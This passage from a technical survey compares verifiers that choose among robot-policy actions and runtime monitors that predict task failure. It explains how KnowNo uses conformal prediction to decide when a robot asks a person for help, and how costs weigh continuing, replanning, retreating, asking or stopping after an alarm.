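The contribution of the comparison between action and video is less clear. In RoboLab, choosing by this comparison alone reached 16%, and by Robometer's rating alone 20%. WISE had only two more successes than Robometer there. On LIBERO its lead over Robometer was 0.9 points, about one standard error. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured what each score adds to the other two.

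The comparison also misses some failures, because the inverse dynamics model recovers the robot's movement but not how the objects respond. If the arm moves just as it does in the video but the yogurt slips out of the gripper, the action still matches the video even though the attempt fails. Selection also takes time, and episodes lasted about three and a half times as long with WISE as with a single candidate.

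### Why other verifiers do better

Several verifiers from 2026 show much larger gains than the scores in the RoboCasa study by Yuan and colleagues.

| Verifier and policy | Test | Candidates | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSpace, OpenVLA | four simulated tasks | 8 | 37.0% | 55.0% |
| VeriSpace, π0-FAST | the same four tasks | 8 | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| DIVER, π0.5 | RoboCasa, 18 tasks | 16 | 43.1% | 54.7% |
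| DIVER, π0.5 | real robot, four tasks | 16 | 58.3% | 71.9% |
| RoboVerify, language model | 520 simulated recoveries | 5 | 19.8% | 46.0% |
| RoboVerify, language model | real robot, three tasks | 5 | 20.8% | 75.0% |
| Estimated reward, Cosmos Policy | RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 4 | 65.9% | 66.8% |

*VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps RoboMonkey's training rule, which favours the action closer to the recorded one, but gives the verifier depth information. The verifier also generates written reasoning about where the gripper and objects are and whether the action would make progress. Removing the depth information lowered the success rate with OpenVLA from 55% to 42%, so depth accounted for much of the gain.

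The gain was much smaller with the stronger policy π0-FAST, at 3.5 points. That is seven more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. In the same comparison, an earlier verifier, V-GPS, lowered the success of both policies. On a real arm, however, VeriSpace improved π0-FAST by about 14 points, to 72.3%. Increasing the number of candidates from eight to 32 raised OpenVLA's success only from 55% to 56%.

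Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, trained their verifier on outcomes instead of resemblance. They ran the policy, noted which runs succeeded, and trained a small network to tell actions in successful runs from actions in failed ones. But a failed run may contain many good actions before the one that made it fail, so labelling every action in that run as a failure would teach the network little about which one mattered.

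DIVER therefore gives more weight to the moments when the policy's candidate actions differ most, such as just before a grasp. Each moment gets the weight exp(βu), where u is how far the difference between candidates is above the average for that run, in standard deviations. With β = 1, a moment one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. On RoboCasa, the same network reached 50.6% with equal weights and 54.7% with these weights. Choosing randomly among the candidates reached 44.1%, one point more than using a single candidate, so nearly all of the gain came from the verifier.

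RoboVerify works with a language-model agent that takes over after π0.5 has failed or is about to. In each round the agent makes five proposals, each with its own measurements of the scene. A program combines the measurements and calculates, for example, how far each proposed gripper position is from the nearest measured points. The same language model then chooses a proposal in a fresh conversation. It is given these numbers and each proposal's claims, but not the reasoning behind the claims, so a persuasive but mistaken argument has less influence.

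To find out what helped, Liu and colleagues repeated 120 of the recoveries with parts of the method removed.

| Method | Recoveries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One proposal | 17.5% |
| Five proposals, random choice | 20.0% |
| Five proposals, choice without the calculated distances | 32.5% |
| RoboVerify | 44.2% |

In this way, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came close to GPT-6 Astra, which recovered 51.4% of the 520 failures with a single proposal per round but cost 7 to 10 times as much per episode.

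The negative result of Yuan and colleagues is compatible with these gains, because the settings differ in several ways that affect the three conditions. RoboVerify starts where a policy has failed or is about to fail, so its choices are more likely to matter. Its five proposals differed substantially in 44.2% of rounds, sometimes in which object to pick up. Different proposals can lead to the same outcome, so this figure isn't comparable with the six mixed states out of 48, but it suggests that the verifier had more to choose from.

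The verifiers also used better information. None of the scores in the study of Cosmos Policy was trained on successes and failures from that set of tasks, while DIVER was trained on 30 attempts at each task in its test. DIVER uses the policy's internal representation of an action, and RoboVerify uses measurements of the present scene, so neither depends on a predicted image. Park and colleagues also ran each candidate in the simulator and gave Robometer the actual result, which raised π0.5's success on RoboCasa from 43.1% to 50.1%. A general judge of progress can help when it is given real outcomes, which suggests that poor predictions may be part of the problem for world action models. But the two studies used different policies, judges and numbers of candidates, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Running DIVER's verifier on the candidates from the 48 states would be a more direct test.

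*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that expanding the verifier brought larger gains than expanding the policy's initial training. The other results suggest that this depends on the policy. A verifier helps most when the policy often proposes a good action but doesn't reliably choose it, and least when the policy's candidates all succeed or all fail.

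A verifier can also face situations it wasn't trained on, such as a new kitchen. VeriSpace raised success from 53% to 71% on two real tasks with unfamiliar objects and positions, and DIVER's verifier still helped on types of task it hadn't trained on. Both results are encouraging, but the robots and surroundings stayed the same. A developer who changes those should compare the verifier's choices with random ones again before relying on its scores.

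## Monitoring the agent as it acts, and when to stop or ask for help

A verifier can only choose among the actions a policy proposes, and in a new kitchen the policy might not propose a good one. A runtime monitor therefore keeps checking after the robot starts to move. It calculates a score from the camera images or the policy's outputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Four warning signs

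The most obvious warning sign is an unfamiliar observation. A monitor can detect one by using a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, then measuring how far these are from the numbers for earlier successful runs. Agia (2026) tested three such monitors in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, using two simulated robots that had to close a box. With ordinary boxes, the monitors rarely raised false alarms. When the boxes had new sizes and proportions, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every successful run.

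A robot can succeed even when the image is unfamiliar, because what is new in it may not matter for the task. For example, it may be able to close a larger box with almost the same movement. A robot can also fail in familiar surroundings, as when a cup slips from its gripper in the kitchen where it trained. With ordinary boxes, the robots failed in 9% of runs. One of the three monitors caught only a quarter of these failures. The other two caught them all, but only after about 16 to 18 seconds.

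A second sign is disagreement among several models, which can show what the training data didn't settle, as in the epistemic POMDP. But agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because they may share a mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) prompted one language model 20 times with different examples and counted how often it chose each option. In some cases it never chose the right one, so that option's estimated probability was zero. Separately trained models would probably differ more than 20 runs of one model, but they can still share gaps in their training data.

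A third sign is inconsistency between successive predictions. Suppose a policy predicts its next 16 movements, executes eight and then predicts the next 16 again, so that the two predictions overlap for eight movements. If it first planned to pass a bottle on the left and now plans to pass it on the right, the robot may hit the bottle. A single pair of predictions can differ by chance because the policy chooses partly at random, so Agia's consistency monitor samples many predictions each time, compares the two distributions and adds up the differences over the run. On the boxes with new proportions, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs.

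This monitor misses robots that fail steadily, for example by standing still or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests with mostly such failures, it caught only 44%. Agia therefore added a monitor for the fourth sign, lack of progress. A vision-language model watches a video of the run so far, reads the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is on course. Together the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, at the price of 7 percentage points more false alarms. The vision-language model needed 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but far too slow for one about to hit something. (These experiments date from 2024, so newer models may do better.)

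| Warning sign | Failure it can miss | Harmless event that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observation | a cup slips in a familiar kitchen | a new tablecloth |
| Disagreement among models | a mistake that all the models share | two equally good ways to hold a mug |
| Inconsistent actions | the robot steadily fills the wrong shelf | a sensible change of plan after someone moves the cup |
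| Lack of progress | a glass falls without warning | slow, careful work |

A monitor that works for one policy may not work for another. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency monitor on larger policies, including π0 and π0.5. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing scores 50%. The monitor scored 51% to 58% in three simulated tests and 55% to 72% on three real tasks, while Agia had measured over 90% on a simulated pushing task. The policies, tasks and thresholds all differed, so the cause of the lower scores is unclear.

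### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Every monitor needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a known average error rate. KnowNo, the method of Ren and colleagues, uses it to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
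2. A second prompt asks the model which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as confidence scores.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it shows them to a person and asks.

To set the threshold, the developer collects n calibration cases, which are situations with a known correct option that played no part in training. Each case gets an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the rule for a tolerated error rate α: sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

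k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a tolerated error of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.36, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities were 0.93 and 0.03, the robot would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead.

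The rule works because the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. If we sort its error score together with theirs, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

### What the guarantee covers

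The exact guarantee is

P(the robot keeps the correct option) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. The probability is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over new cases. For one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be somewhere between 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

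Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. Keeping the correct option leads to success only if all three assumptions hold.

A task with several steps can fail at any of them, so a 90% guarantee for each step would not give a 90% guarantee for the whole task. KnowNo gives each calibration task the error score of its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same kind of score and also fine-tunes the language model.

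The robot may have to ask for help often to meet the guarantee. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the model was not told. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when the robot never asked, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. A weaker model can still meet the target by asking more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, plans reached the target with both GPT-3.5 and the stronger PaLM-2L, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

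The weak point is the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases involve ordinary appliances, for which the robot keeps the correct option 95% of the time. The other 10% involve unusual appliances, for which it does so only 45% of the time. The average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

as promised. In a home where every appliance is unusual, the rate is 45%. The robot may not even ask more often there, because the model can be confidently wrong. If it gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.9, only that option remains and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave.

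The developer can recalibrate with cases from the new home. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label their cases for a single-step task and about four hours for a task with several steps, so recalibrating is practical for a warehouse but probably not for every household. Another option is robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies to planning. It uses a threshold that allows for a limited amount of change. Someone has to decide how much change to allow for, which is hard for a situation nobody has seen.

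Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for an alarm. Agia set it from the scores of successful runs, which guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms in similar successful runs. The method doesn't limit how many failures are missed, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the guarantee. The lowest false alarm rate it can guarantee depends on the number of successful runs used. With ten, as in a test where a real robot pushed a chair, that rate is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

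### Robot monitors on unseen tasks

Liu and colleagues trained their monitor, ReAP, on successful and failed runs. One part of it estimates the risk of failure from the current images. The other predicts how the policy's proposed movements will change the scene and estimates the risk after those changes. ReAP raises an alarm if either estimate passes its threshold, so it can warn before a bad movement begins.

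The main measure gives higher scores for earlier warnings of failure. A failed run scores 1 − t/T if the alarm comes at time t in a run of length T, and 0 if no alarm comes. A successful run scores 1 if there is no alarm and 0 otherwise. The final score is the mean of the average for failed runs and the average for successful runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm at the start.

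ReAP scored 0.701 when monitoring the OpenVLA policy on ten long LIBERO tasks, and the best earlier monitor scored 0.622. When the researchers trained the monitors on seven of these tasks and tested them on the other three, ReAP scored 0.568 and the best of the others 0.556. This lead of 0.012, down from 0.079, is much smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.064 for ReAP). All the monitors scored close to 0.5 in this second test, which is what a useless monitor would get.

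Even this test was easier than a new task would be, because the thresholds came from runs on the three unseen tasks, and a robot has no such runs when it faces a task for the first time.

ReAP performed better with a new policy on familiar tasks. It scored 0.746 on π0's runs after training on OpenVLA's, compared with 0.780 after training on π0's own. On OpenVLA's runs, it scored 0.629 after training on π0's, compared with 0.701 after training on OpenVLA's own. What a failure looks like seems to depend more on the task than on the policy.

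On real robots, ReAP had the highest score on two of three tasks, but each task had its own monitor, trained on runs of that task. The robots kept going after an alarm so that the researchers could compare all the monitors on the same runs. The results therefore show how well ReAP predicts failures, but not how many an intervention would have prevented.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) found a similar pattern in language-model agents that handle customer service, call software functions or interview simulated patients. Its monitor, Precog-RM, turns each action and reply from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small network combines these into a single point for the whole run. For each new task, the monitor needs a few labelled runs, typically four successes and four failures. It averages the points for each group and predicts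 that a new run will end like the group whose average is closer.

The measure is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen successful run a better score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. All the test tasks were new. When the runs also came from a language model not used in training, the average was 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two other models' runs. Including the tested model's runs in training gave about 0.86, so most of the monitor's ability carried over to new models.

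It did not carry over to new benchmarks.

| Training | Customer service | Function calls | Patient interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

An untrained network does fairly well because the labelled runs from each task contain useful information. Training on the other benchmarks made the predictions slightly worse, so a developer who moves an agent to a new kind of work should not expect a monitor trained on other work to help.

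Precog-RM can also judge unfinished runs and abstain when it is unsure. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it judged 45% of customer-service runs before they ended and was right on 84% of them. On patient interviews, its early predictions were close to chance. It abstained more often there, which limits the harm, but it still made some confident predictions.

Some failures have no earlier warning signs. Gill and colleagues took completed patient interviews and had the same language model give its final diagnosis ten more times for each one. For the three models in the main tests, between 17% and 34% of interviews led to a substantial mix of right and wrong diagnoses. For a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the figure was 3%. In such cases, no monitor that reads only the interview can reliably predict whether the diagnosis will be right.

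### Continue, replan, retreat, stop or ask

After an alarm, the robot can continue, make a new plan, return to a safe earlier state, stop, or ask a person. Replanning helps only if the new plan accounts for what went wrong. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot has to walk along a row of cells and turn on a light, but its planner has no information about doors. When a door blocks the way, the robot detects that its last move did not have the expected effect, but planning again with the same information would produce the same move.

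The robot instead learns by trial and error to open the door. One action it can try is handing control back to the planner, so it only has to learn how to get past the obstacle. It can then pass several doors by switching between the planner and what it has learned. This approach suits places where failed attempts do little harm.

A robot can retreat only while it can still undo what it has done, for example by setting a tray back on the table. Stopping isn't always safe, since a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil creates a new danger. Asking for help requires someone who is available and knows the answer.

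The best choice depends on how likely the run is to fail and how bad each mistake would be. The table gives invented penalties, in points, for a robot carrying a tray of glasses. The last four columns show the average penalty at different probabilities of failure.

| Response | Cost if the run was going well | Cost if it was about to fail | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | **1.0** | 5.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
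| Replan | 1 | 60 | 1.6 | **4.0** | 6.9 | 18.7 |
| Retreat | 4 | 30 | 4.3 | 5.3 | **6.6** | 11.8 |
| Ask | 8 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 | **8.6** |
| Stop | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The first cost column shows the points lost to a false alarm, except in the row for continuing, where the 100 points are lost to a missed failure. With these values, the robot should continue if the probability of failure is below about 2%, and ask if it is above about 17%. Stopping always loses more points than asking, so the robot should stop only if nobody can answer and the probability of failure is above about 60%.

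The robot can't tell from an alarm alone which column applies. Liu and colleagues compared two alarm rules on a set of 150 OpenVLA runs, half of which failed. When either part of ReAP could raise the alarm, it caught 62 of the 75 failures but raised 21 false alarms. When both parts had to agree, it caught 41 failures and raised 6 false alarms. Under the stricter rule, a run with an alarm had an 87% chance of failing, so the robot should ask for help. Under the looser rule, even a run without an alarm had a 19% chance of failing, so at these costs the policy should almost never run unsupervised.

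The same monitor would be much less useful for a robot that fails in only 1% of runs. In 10,000 runs, the stricter rule would catch about 55 of the 100 failures and raise about 790 false alarms, so a run with an alarm would have only about a 6% chance of failing. Replanning would then be the response that loses the fewest points. Asking for help after every alarm would save about 4,900 points on the failures caught but lose about 6,300 on false alarms, which is worse than having no monitor.

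This calculation assumes that the monitor catches the same share of failures and raises false alarms at the same rate as before. On an unseen task, nobody knows these rates in advance, and the results for ReAP suggest they can be much worse. Until the developer has recorded enough runs of the new task to measure them, the robot should ask for help early, especially before an action it can't undo.
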